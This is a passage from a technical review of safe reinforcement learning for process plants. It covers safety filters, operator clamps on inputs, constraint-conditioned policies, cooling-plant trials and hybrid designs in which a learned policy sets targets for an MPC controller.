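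Alternatively, they can treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then learns only about actions that reach the plant, and the training calculation passes back through the projection. This adds the projection's Jacobian to the formula as a factor. The Jacobian is a table of how each executed input changes with each requested one. While u3 is at its limit, its entry in that table is zero, so the calculation again provides no information about u3.

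The information lost is the same, but the practical effect can differ. A real critic is only approximate, and according to Markgraf and colleagues, its errors may leave a slope that happens to help, whereas the zero in the Jacobian is exact and always there. To illustrate, they let a policy for a simulated four-rotor drone take 50 training steps from a single state. The policy reached the best action, which was also safe, when there was no filter, but fell short with a filter in either place.

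They also prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable value. The two produce identical training updates for one family of methods, in which the policy is random and the critic estimates the value of states but not actions. The choice between them matters mainly for deterministic policies whose critic estimates the value of actions.

### Penalties for needing a correction

The usual remedy, when the filter is part of the environment, is to subtract a penalty from the reward r whenever the filter has to intervene:

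r′ = r − w‖u − Φ(x, u)‖²

The weight w sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, a request for +5 earns less reward than a request for +0.5, so the critic's gradient points back toward the allowed region. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often worked better than constant penalties or no penalty.

The penalty also changes what the policy optimizes. A policy that explores by randomly varying its actions will overshoot a limit about half the time if it aims exactly at it, and will be penalized each time. It can avoid this by aiming a little lower. On a plant whose economic optimum lies at a limit, a heavy penalty could recreate the safety margin that MPC was meant to remove.

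When the filter is part of the policy, designers usually add the distance between the requested and executed actions to the policy's training loss. This term accounts only for the current correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties, which makes the method similar to the reward penalty.

In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, however, this arrangement matched or outperformed an improved version of the one with the filter in the environment, across a range of test environments. For a plant, putting the filter in the environment looks like the better starting point, since it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and does not require differentiating the filter.

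Ignoring the filter when calculating the gradient, as if every requested action had reached the plant, replaces missing information with false information. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested this shortcut on a simulated four-legged robot with a filter inside the policy. In an environment very different from the training one, the robot succeeded in 61.4% of runs after training with the exact Jacobian and 6.2% after training with the shortcut. This is one system and one filter, but the size of the drop suggests that a gradient with missing information is much safer to learn from than one that credits an input with effects it did not have.

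### The same filter in training and in use

If a policy trains and later runs behind the same filter, filtering need not reduce its final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for what it calls a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. An action is safe if the system can still avoid failure forever afterwards, so the filter has to work with the largest possible set of safe states.

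A perfect filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy's actions safe, so no policy can earn more behind the filter than the best safe policy does. The highest reward achievable behind the filter therefore equals that of the best safe policy, and a policy that comes within some small margin of it behind the filter is within the same margin of the best safe policy.

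The proof assumes that training always starts from a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the plant's dynamics nor the filter changes over time. It also covers only the result that training approaches in the long run, which a learning method may take very long to reach. Aliasing is one possible cause of slow learning. A real filter usually relies on a cautious approximation of the safe set, so the policy cannot earn rewards in the safe states that the approximation excludes.

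Learning with a filter can be faster than aliasing might suggest, because a learner that cannot crash does not spend its early training crashing. On Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. Cinun and Hu found that their robot reached 90% success in training with 30.6% fewer steps of experience than without a filter.

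For partial overrides, the most important assumption is that the filter does not change. This is true of limits that engineers set once, such as the range of a valve, but not once an operator enters a limit that was absent in training.

### A filter added only in use

Earlier studies of control systems, which Oh and colleagues review, found that a policy designed without regard to a filter may keep requesting unsafe actions. The filter overrides each one, and the system can oscillate around the boundary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured the cost in a simulated game between two four-legged robots. One robot has to reach a line that the other defends, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They trained policies by four standard methods without a filter, then tested each with and without one:

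| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

With the filter added, three of the four policies won less often, even though an unsafe robot loses and these policies were about as safe as before or safer. Only the weakest policy won more often. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower win rates to frequent interventions, because these policies had never learned to work with the filter. Policies trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games and were safe in 87.9%. In a symmetric version of the game, where each robot tries to reach the other's line, adding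 the filter raised safety in all four cases but changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points in either direction. The results varied a good deal between training runs, so these figures are rough.

Changing a policy's actions can also make it fail by taking it into unfamiliar states. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two models that had learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Without a filter, it hit the obstacle every time, although it often finished the task. A filter that made the smallest safe change to each movement prevented every collision, but one model's success rate fell from 30% to 5% on the first task and from 45% to 5% on the second. The filter had pushed the arm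 around the obstacle into positions that the demonstrations hardly covered, and the model's movements from there were unreliable.

The other model was less affected, rising from 35% to 40% on the sponge and falling from 70% to 40% on the drawer. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the small rise means little.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the repetitive demonstrations with the same number of varied ones, which reached the goal by curved or offset paths. With the filter on, success rose to between 65% and 75% across both models and tasks, even though these demonstrations included no blocking obstacle. Demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle raised success to between 75% and 90%. Varied training did not replace the filter, however. When the researchers switched it off for one of the models, the arm still collided in 20% of attempts after the first kind of training and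 35% after the second.

Another way to avoid unfamiliar states is to change how the filter intervenes. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compared a filter that steers a robot arm away from a person with one that only slows or stops it along its intended path. When the arm sorted blocks next to a person, it succeeded in 43% of attempts with the steering filter and 80% with the braking filter. In three simulated tasks, the average success rates were 4% and 72%. The researchers had left speed out of the policy's inputs, so slowing or stopping the arm did not give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

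A plant controller can similarly scale every move by the same factor. If u3 in the small plant can make only half of the move that the policy requests, clipping it leaves y1 at 0.74 and y2 at 0.26. Halving all three moves gives 0.5 and 0, so the plant moves less far but in the right direction. However, if an operator freezes u3 completely, this method reduces all three moves to zero. Römer and colleagues likewise designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work, because a robot that only brakes will wait forever in front of a wall.

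A filter that steers can also leave the system stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with a learned policy that proposed four manoeuvres, each toward a different parking space. In 50 runs, a wall blocked the side the policy initially preferred. With a filter that corrected only the most likely manoeuvre, the car had no collisions but did not park in any run. With a filter that considered all four, it parked in 48 runs when the filter looked one second ahead and in all 50 when it looked two seconds ahead. The small plant with u3 held is stuck in much the same way, but when a policy outputs a single action, the filter has no alternatives to choose from.

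### The diabetes study

Adding a filter does not always reduce performance. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight learning methods on simulated patients with diabetes. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals, and the main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Each policy was trained on a single patient, and when tested on other patients, most kept glucose in range for about 8 to 13 percentage points less of the time.

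The researchers then added a filter they call a predictive shield. It uses a learned model to predict the glucose curve for each of the policy's most likely doses combined with possible meals, then makes doses that lead out of range less likely. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in range by about 14 points for two of the strongest methods, to 93% and 95%. For type 1 patients, it raised time in range by 8 and 5 points for the same two methods.

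Two differences from the robot studies probably explain much of the contrast. Keeping glucose in range was both the safety limit and the task, so an intervention that improved safety usually improved task performance too. On the robots, avoiding an obstacle and reaching the goal required different movements. The shield also compares complete actions by their predicted effects, whereas clipping removes part of an action and applies the rest.

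A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again. The predictive shield hardly helped the weakest method, which kept patients in range less than half the time, because the shield could only choose among that policy's own suggestions. For type 2 patients without pumps, it made glucose more variable under three of the eight methods, although time in range rose. Kwon and colleagues note that these results all come from simulation.

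### A filter removed after training

Removing a filter exposes whatever the policy learned to request while the filter was correcting it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots to cross a space without colliding. A central filter prevented every collision during training. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, they then switched it off:

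| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Learning from executed actions, plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 93.4% |

In this experiment, the soft actor-critic's critic estimated the value of the actions the policy requested, before the filter changed them. Requests to drive straight to the goal through another robot earned full reward because the filter always steered the robots apart. The policy therefore became very good at reaching goals, but training gave it no incentive to avoid collisions.

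In the second row, the penalty remedy kept most of the robots from reaching their destinations. The penalty applied both to interventions by the filter and to movement toward a limit, and in a crowded space every route approaches some limit.

Learning only from the actions that the robots carried out removes aliasing, but 8% of episodes still ended in a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute these collisions to a gap in the training data, which contained almost no near-collisions because the filter had prevented them. For the last row, they generated near-collisions artificially and trained the policy to copy what the filter would have done. With 16 robots instead of three, collisions returned in 7% of episodes, compared with 100% without this extra training.

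A plant could run into the same problem when someone widens a limit. Suppose a policy was trained while u3 could rise by at most 0.5, and it learned to request +5 because requests for +0.5 and +5 had the same effect. If an engineer later raises the limit to 2, u3 will rise by 2. Widening a limit is usually harmless with MPC, but here the old limit was keeping the policy's increases small. Engineers can check for this by comparing requested with executed actions in the plant's records before they change the limit.

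### Which case an operator's clamp resembles

An operator's clamp on u3 most resembles a filter added only at deployment, because the policy trained with the full range of u3. Releasing the clamp is not normally like removing a filter that was present during training, because the policy learned nothing while the clamp was on. It would be if the policy kept learning during operation, since after a week behind the clamp the policy might have drifted toward outputting actions that nobody would want the plant to carry out.

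The robot figures are a poor guide to plants because clamps differ from the filters in these studies. A safety filter intervenes only near danger and checks that its correction is safe, whereas a clamp applies all the time and nothing checks its effect on the CVs. In the small plant, clipping u3 satisfies the operator's limit, but y2 drifts 0.51 off target. The robot tests were also short, while a clamp can last for days, so even a small error in each action has much longer to do harm.

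Other differences favour plants. A stable process usually settles somewhere even if its inputs are wrong (tank levels are an exception), and the PID loops beneath the policy keep working. A robot that loses its balance has no similar protection. The robot arms had also learned from at most a few hundred demonstrations of each task, while a plant policy would more likely train in a simulator over a much wider range of conditions. Its designers decide whether those conditions include long periods with one input fixed.

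The diabetes study is closer to a plant in that insulin acts slowly and the patient has to stay within a range. But it has essentially one controlled variable, so it could not show the main effect of a clamp on a plant, which is that the other inputs have to take over several jobs at once. None of these studies held one of several interacting inputs for hours while a learned policy controlled the rest. The mechanism should still apply to plants, because any fixed policy that receives no information about a limit will keep acting as if the limit were not there. The size of the loss has to be measured on the plant in question.

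### A bound on the lost return

A mathematical guarantee would be a useful substitute for such tests. Jun and Joa offer one, which limits how much expected return a filter can cost. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.) If π is the original policy and π̃ is the policy with the filter, then:

J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − (√2 γ ε / (1 − γ)²) √δ

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and ε is the most any single action can change the expected return compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The term δ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the filtered policy's action probabilities depart from the original ones, across all states.

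The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound very loose for policies that give substantial weight to distant rewards. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100. A δ of 0.01 corresponds to shifting a bell-shaped distribution of actions by about a seventh of its standard deviation, and the bound then allows a loss of 1,400. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the shift would have to be about a thousandth of a standard deviation. With γ at 0.5 and the same δ, the bound allows a loss of 0.28 out of a possible 2, which is informative. But a policy with that discount factor gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead, and many plants take far longer to respond.

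The bound gives no information for a freeze. A random policy spreads its probability over many values of u3, while the frozen input has only one, so the divergence between them is infinite. The divergence is also infinite for a deterministic policy whenever the freeze changes its action. Jun and Joa assume that δ is finite, but this seems doubtful even for their own filter, which outputs a single trajectory that they represent as a distribution whose spread shrinks to zero. An intermediate step in their proof uses a measure of distance that never exceeds 1. That version of the bound stays finite under a freeze, but it allows a loss of 19,800 in the example with γ at 0.99.

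The bound also compares the filtered policy with the unfiltered one, which may have earned its return by doing what the operator has now forbidden. In the parking simulation, the policy's average return was 528 with no obstacles. With the wall in place and the longer look-ahead, it was 366 with the filter that considered all four manoeuvres and 213 with the one that considered only the most likely. Part of the drop from 528 was unavoidable because any policy would have to avoid the wall. The gap between 366 and 213 is more useful because it measures how much return was lost by choosing the worse filter under the same limit. Engineers can make the same comparison for a clamp by running the clipped policy in a plant simulator alongside an MPC controller that has the same input frozen.

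## Training learned controllers to accept limits set at run time

A clipped policy does badly because nothing in its input changes when an operator freezes a variable. One remedy is to add the current limits to the input and vary them during training, but the training then has to cover many situations. With n MVs that can each be free or frozen, there are 2^n combinations, or 1,024 for 10 MVs. Operators can also set each limit to any value and may change it several times a shift.

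What the policy learns from one combination may be of little use in another. Suppose the controller of the small plant has to raise y1 by 1 and hold y2. These are the smallest moves that do it:

| Frozen MV | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.51 |
| u1 | 0 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| u2 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| u3 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The first three rows contain only small upward moves, which give a network trained on them no indication of the last row. Engineers may prefer a compromise over moves of 10 units, but the network would have to learn the compromise from examples too. MPC needs no examples because it calculates every row from the same gains.

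### Limits in the policy's input

An ordinary policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. A constraint-conditioned policy, π(a | s, c), also receives the current limits c. Training looks for the parameters θ that earn the most reward on average over many sets of limits:

maximize over θ: E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, c_t) ], with c drawn from p(c) and a_t allowed by c_t

Here p(c) is the distribution from which the designers draw limits, and γ is again the discount factor.

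The input c must include the high and low bounds of every MV and CV, preferably as distances from the current value, so that zero always means no room to move. It must also include a flag for each MV showing whether the controller may use it, and one for each CV showing whether to control it. The bounds cannot replace the flags, because the controller has to move a clamped MV to its new value but must leave a frozen one alone.

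Third, the policy needs the actual value of each frozen MV as an input. When an operator moves a frozen u3 by hand, the policy has to move u1 and u2 about 20 times as far to compensate. Without u3's value, it can respond only after the CVs have drifted.

A training loop could then run as follows:

1. Draw a starting state and a set of limits.
2. Run the policy in a simulator and change the limits at random times, by narrowing one, freezing an MV, dropping a CV or releasing something.
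3. Hold each frozen MV at the simulated operator's value, and occasionally move it.
4. Calculate the reward from the limits in force at that moment, and store them with the action that the plant actually received.
5. Update the policy and repeat.

Some freezes should last many times longer than the plant takes to settle, so that training includes the slow drift that a long freeze can cause.

The choice of p(c) also matters. With 10 MVs, freezing each with a probability of one half leaves all of them free in only one draw in 1,024, so the controller would rarely train on the most common case. With a probability of one tenth, all are free in 35% of draws, but any particular set of three is frozen only about once in 2,000. Real overrides probably also cluster, since trouble in one part of a unit leads operators to clamp several neighbouring variables. The plant's records of limit changes are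 therefore a better starting point than freezing each variable independently. Random combinations should supplement the records, because operators may set combinations that have not occurred before.

Some training examples can come from existing data. An operator's limit changes which actions are allowed and how they are rewarded, but not how the plant responds to them, so a period in which u3 happened to stay constant can serve as an example of a freeze. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe a similar method for targets called hindsight experience replay, which relabels a run that missed its target as if the outcome it reached had been the target. This works only with learning methods that can use actions chosen by a different policy.

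### Two methods from 2023

Researchers started with a much smaller problem, in which only one number varies, the budget for a run's total cost. Cost typically counts the time steps spent in violation, so lowering the budget from 20 to 10 reduces how many violations are acceptable. An operator who lowers a temperature limit from 369 to 368 is instead changing what counts as a violation.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them with 13 budgets from 10 to 70. Most earlier methods fixed the budget before training, so a new budget meant a new policy. Their method, CCPO, first learns to estimate future reward and future cost in a form that separates the budget ε from everything else:

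Q(s, a | ε) = ψ(s, a)ᵀ z(ε)

Only the vector z depends on the budget. If z changes smoothly, three budgets are enough to estimate the values for those in between. The second part of CCPO calculates an improved distribution of actions for any budget, including ones absent from the data:

q(a | s, ε) ∝ π(a | s, ε) exp((Q_r − λ Q_c) / η)

Q_r is the expected reward and Q_c the expected cost. The method solves for λ, the penalty weight on cost, separately for each budget. η controls how far one update can move from the old policy. The method then trains the policy to imitate q across many budgets.

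For budgets absent from training, the robots exceeded them by these average amounts:

| Task | CCPO | Budget added to the state | Mixture of single-budget policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car-Circle | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant-Run | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

The middle column shows poor results for simply adding the limits to the input, but those policies had trained with only three budgets, which Yao and colleagues consider too few for a network to distinguish the conditions. A plant simulator can draw new limits for every run, so this method may do better there. The last column shows results for a weighted average of the actions of two policies, each trained for one of the nearest budgets. This average had the smallest excess on Ant-Run and by far the largest on Drone-Run.

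Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess. The bound applies to a single budget within the trained range and shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training budgets grows. The refinery controller that Vargan and colleagues studied has 58 limits. Three values for each would make about 5 × 10^27 combinations, which is too many for training to cover evenly.

The other method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), learns from recorded runs without trying anything on the plant. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which receives the recent states and actions along with two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost that occurred from these targets.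 A user who wants more caution enters a lower cost target.

The two targets can conflict if no recorded run earned that much reward at so little cost. Liu and colleagues therefore added artificial examples that pair impossible targets with the best recorded run within the cost limit, so that the network learns to give up reward before exceeding the limit. With the limit scaled to 1, CDT's average cost was 0.72 with these examples and 1.54 without them. A plain transformer with a cost target added to its input averaged 4.42, so the extra input alone was again not enough to keep the cost within the limit.

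Within the range of the data, CDT's cost followed the target closely. When the target rose above the highest cost in the data, the cost levelled off, which Liu and colleagues count as safe extrapolation. But this was extrapolation to looser limits, where ignoring the change does no harm, and operators mostly tighten limits. On more complex tasks, *GAS* (2026) found that CDT exceeded tight limits and became too cautious as the limits loosened, while its own method stayed within the limits across the whole range.

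### Several budgets at once

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) handles changing budgets by switching between policies trained in advance. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single policy, trained with a cost penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. It reports a better balance of reward and cost than representative earlier methods.

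Changing several budgets at once matters more for plants. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) found that CDT, which adapts to a single unseen budget, severely violated its constraints when given unseen combinations of budgets. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a newer type of network, helped but still did not satisfy every constraint.

CORMA gives each constraint its own small network, which estimates how much reward is achievable within that constraint's budget. Another network, the router, weights these estimates and combines them into one reward target for the policy. If the estimates are equally uncertain, the combined target is centred on their weighted average. Suppose one budget allows a reward of 100 and another only 40. Equal weights would give a target of 70, which is too high for the second budget, so the router has to learn to put nearly all the weight on the tighter one.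 In tests by Ni and colleagues, CORMA adapted better to unseen combinations than earlier methods.

All these methods vary how much cost a run may accumulate, and none freezes an input. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) comes slightly closer to doing so, because the set of allowed actions changes during operation. However, the system tightens that set according to its own predictions of risk and enforces it by projecting the policy's action onto it, as the filters in the previous section do.

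### New values, new combinations and new kinds of limit

A new value for a familiar limit is probably the easiest change for a conditioned policy, since it often lies between values from training. A new combination of freezes is harder because each flag is either on or off, which leaves nothing to interpolate between, and switching one flag can change the right moves from half a unit to 10 units.

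A learned policy cannot accept a kind of limit that its input does not represent. Suppose u1 and u2 load the same cooling system, and an operator wants their sum to rise by no more than 0.3. A policy that receives only a separate bound for each MV cannot be given this limit. The operator could cap each increase at 0.15, but that would also rule out acceptable moves such as +0.25 and +0.05. In MPC, the new limit can be added to the optimization problem as another constraint.

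Designers could reserve some of the controller's inputs for limits of the form b1u1 + b2u2 + b3u3 ≤ d and draw the coefficients at random during training. This would cover many combinations of known variables, but the controller would have to train on even more situations. Neither this approach nor MPC can constrain an output that nobody measures or models.

### Applying the limits when the action is chosen

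Another approach avoids much of this by learning to predict the consequences of actions instead of learning which action to take. At each step, the controller searches the actions that the current limits allow, A(c), for the one with the highest predicted value:

a_t = argmax Q(s_t, a), over all a in A(c_t)

If an operator freezes u3, the search considers only actions that leave u3 unchanged. A cap on u1 + u2 removes more candidates. Neither change requires retraining. Bloor and colleagues cite supply-chain work by Burtea and Tsay that solves a constrained optimization problem over the learned value function at every step, which guarantees that the chosen action is feasible.

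However, Q also includes rewards from later steps, and it is normally estimated for a policy that can use every input at those steps. Suppose y1 in the small plant is 1 too low, and each move carries a penalty of 0.1 times its squared size. Correcting the error incurs a total penalty of about 0.04 with all three MVs free, but 20 with u3 frozen. A value function learned with every MV free therefore assigns almost no penalty to the remaining error, so the search can keep leaving most of it for u3 to correct at the next step, even though u3 will still be frozen.

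Adding the limits to the value function's input, as Q(s, a, c), would solve this, but training would then have to sample limits again. The search would still enforce every limit on the MVs exactly, however poor the predictions were. Designers could also train a model of the plant and use it to plan several steps ahead, holding u3 constant throughout. This is MPC with a learned model, and it takes more computation at each step than a policy does.

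### The cooling-plant trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence from real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tested a learned controller on chiller plants, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university and a large mixed-use building. The controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running.

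Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all 59 constraints on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach. The controller discarded any candidate for which a predicted measurement came within one standard deviation of its limit, calculated across the ten networks' predictions. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of decisions, it tried a promising but less certain action to learn more.

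The networks predict a temperature, which the system then compares with the limit. Changing that limit from 45 to 44 °F therefore changes only the comparison, not the networks. A limit on some other measurement would need a new prediction. The system retrained daily on its accumulated data, so adding that prediction might have been fairly quick if the records already contained the measurement.

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch between controllers and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than Trane's controller, which Trane had tuned beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when equipment ran near its maximum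 capacity and there was less to optimize. The learned controller satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as Trane's did.

Sometimes the constraints conflicted and ruled out every candidate action. The learned controller then returned the whole plant to the rule-based one, so one extra limit could stop all optimization, as can happen with an MPC system that turns itself off. Soft limits would avoid this, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to elicit penalty values for them. The building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every constraint in advance. Engineers found some unnecessary constraints by looking for actions that Trane's controller had taken and the learned one could not.

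The networks' predictions also sometimes did not depend on the actions. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in the historical data, and a network could predict energy use with low average error from the weather and the load alone. But it could not compare one action with another. Luo and colleagues found this by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers, and checking whether the prediction changed as expected. They fixed it by restricting the networks' inputs and training only on data from the learned controller's operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from Trane's controller.

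A long clamp could cause the same problem again. If operators hold a setting constant for two months while the system retrains every day, the recent data will contain nothing about that setting's effect. Engineers should repeat these sensitivity tests before they release a clamp of that length.

The plants also had two operating modes. In cold weather they could cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, and different settings then applied. The controller always produced a value for every setting, and the plant ignored those that did not apply. This resembles a mask for frozen variables, except that a frozen flow still affects the plant. Luo and colleagues report no trial in which an operator held one setting for hours while the controller ran the others.

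### Changed limits in process-control research

Research on chemical processes has hardly tested controllers with limits that change at run time. Bloor and colleagues, in their survey, describe constrained reinforcement learning as a problem with given thresholds. They criticize the standard version for keeping violations low only on average, whereas plants usually need limits to hold at every step. Their section on policies that adapt during operation covers changes to targets, not limits. A goal-conditioned policy receives a setpoint g as well as the state, and one of their examples tracks several setpoints in a culture of microbes. The mathematics would be almost the same if limits and availability flags replaced g. They also find a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use, so the first good results with changing limits would probably come from simulators.

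The benchmarks have the same gap. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated chemical processes for testing learned controllers. Its constraint demonstration required a reactor to stay between 321 and 327 K, with the same band in training and testing. A penalty for violations reduced the measured probability of a violation from 7.3% to 0.03%. This shows that a policy can learn one fixed band, but leaves untested how the policy would respond if an operator lowered the upper limit to 325 K.

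PC-Gym does test policies on a disturbance outside the training range. Two policies, one using soft actor-critic and the other DDPG, were trained with reactor inlet temperatures between 330 and 370 K. On disturbances within that range, the soft actor-critic policy fell short of an ideal controller by 77 points on average, and the DDPG policy by 139. At 375 K, only five degrees outside the range, the shortfalls were 525 and 408, so the soft actor-critic policy was now worse. Its more aggressive control, which had helped with familiar disturbances, caused a large temperature spike. This was a single disturbance on one reactor, but it is a good reason not to choose a policy for unfamiliar limits by its performance on familiar ones.

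*PC-Gym* (Bloor et al.) describes four processes with at most two MVs each. Freezing one MV leaves at most one free, so testing how a policy redistributes its moves among several remaining inputs requires a plant with more MVs.

### A test with held-out freezes

A simulated unit with 10 MVs and fewer CVs has 45 ways to freeze two MVs and 120 ways to freeze three. The policy trains with no freezes, with each single freeze and with 35 of the pairs. The other 10 pairs and all the triples are held out for testing. Engineers can pick about half of the held-out pairs at random. The rest should be the pairs that leave the worst-conditioned gain matrix, because a policy trained on easy cases is most likely to fail on them. In the small plant, this would mean training on freezes of u1 and u2 and testing on u3.

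The tests then move step by step away from the training conditions:

| Test | Frozen MVs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Combinations from training | New values within the trained range |
| Tighter | Combinations from training | Tighter than any in training |
| New pairs | The 10 held-out pairs | Within the trained range |
| New triples | All 120 triples | Within the trained range |
| New kind | None | A cap on the sum of two MVs |

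Ni and colleagues offer a way to measure how far a set of budgets κ lies from the nearest set κ′ in training, across N constraints:

d = min over κ′ of √( (1/N) Σ ((κ_i − κ′_i) / κ′_i)² )

This distance measure needs two changes for a plant. The differences should be divided by each variable's normal range instead of by the limit, because a limit can be zero. The largest individual change is also more informative than an average over all constraints, which hides a large change in one of them. With 58 limits, for example, halving one gives a distance of only 0.07.

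Each run should begin with every MV free. The simulated operator freezes the chosen MVs during a disturbance, keeps them frozen for at least ten times the plant's settling time, moves one of them by hand halfway through, and then releases them. Yao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues set the budget before each run, so they did not test changes made during a run.

Three other controllers should be tested on the same runs. One is a policy whose actions are clipped to the limits but which does not receive them as input, to show whether the conditioning helps. Another is an MPC controller with a perfect model, like the one PC-Gym uses as its ideal. The third is a policy trained only for that freeze. If MPC also does badly, the plant lacks the freedom to do better. If the specialized policy does well and the general one does not, the general policy did not generalize. If both policies fail where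 MPC succeeds, the fault probably lies in the learning method or the reward.

For each combination, engineers should record the largest violation of any limit, the economic loss compared with MPC, the largest move in any remaining MV and the size of the jump at release. They should repeat the training from several random starts and report the worst combinations as well as the average, since one dangerous combination among ten barely changes the average.

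Held-out tests measure whether a training method generalizes. Before using a particular policy on a plant, engineers can also train and test it on every likely combination of frozen MVs. With 10 MVs, there are 176 combinations with up to three frozen, few enough to simulate them all, although not with every possible value of the limits. The control system can then keep a list of the combinations that passed and switch to a conventional controller when an operator's next freeze would produce one not on the list.

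## Learned policies that set targets for a constraint-enforcing controller

A learned policy can choose targets, such as a production rate or a purity, instead of moving the plant's inputs itself. An MPC controller or a set of PID loops then pursues those targets within the operator's limits. MPC already redistributes moves to other inputs when an operator clamps one, so the policy needs less training on combinations of limits. Another reason for such hybrids, given in a survey by Bloor and colleagues, is that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a plant is stable or that a variable settles exactly at its setpoint, both of which process engineers expect.

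### One clamp through both layers

Suppose a policy for the small plant runs every five minutes. It reads the measurements and prices and writes targets for y1 and y2. The MPC controller runs every minute, looks for resting values of u1, u2 and u3 that meet those targets within the current limits, and makes the first move towards them.

The policy now raises the target for y1 by 1 and leaves the target for y2 unchanged. If an operator has clamped u1, the controller raises u2 and u3 by 0.53 each and reaches both targets. The policy needs no information about the clamp. A policy that moved the inputs directly and had its first action clipped would have left both CVs 0.28 below target.

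If the operator has clamped u3 instead, the same targets require +10 from u1 and −10 from u2. If, as before, u1 can rise by only 3 and y2 has priority, y1 rises by just 0.3.

The lower layer has kept every MV within its bounds and would have done so even with a target of 50. It protects CV limits less firmly, because they are usually soft and depend on the model. It cannot ensure that the target still makes sense. Here u1 has no upward range left, so if a disturbance lowers y1 by 0.1, the controller cannot correct it without moving y2. If the policy had had information about the clamp, leaving y1 alone might have been the better choice.

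PID loops reject disturbances and respect each valve's range, but when an operator freezes one loop, the others do not compensate for it. If the policy sends setpoints for u1, u2 and u3 straight to their loops, a clamp affects the policy in the same way as clipping.

### When the target is out of reach

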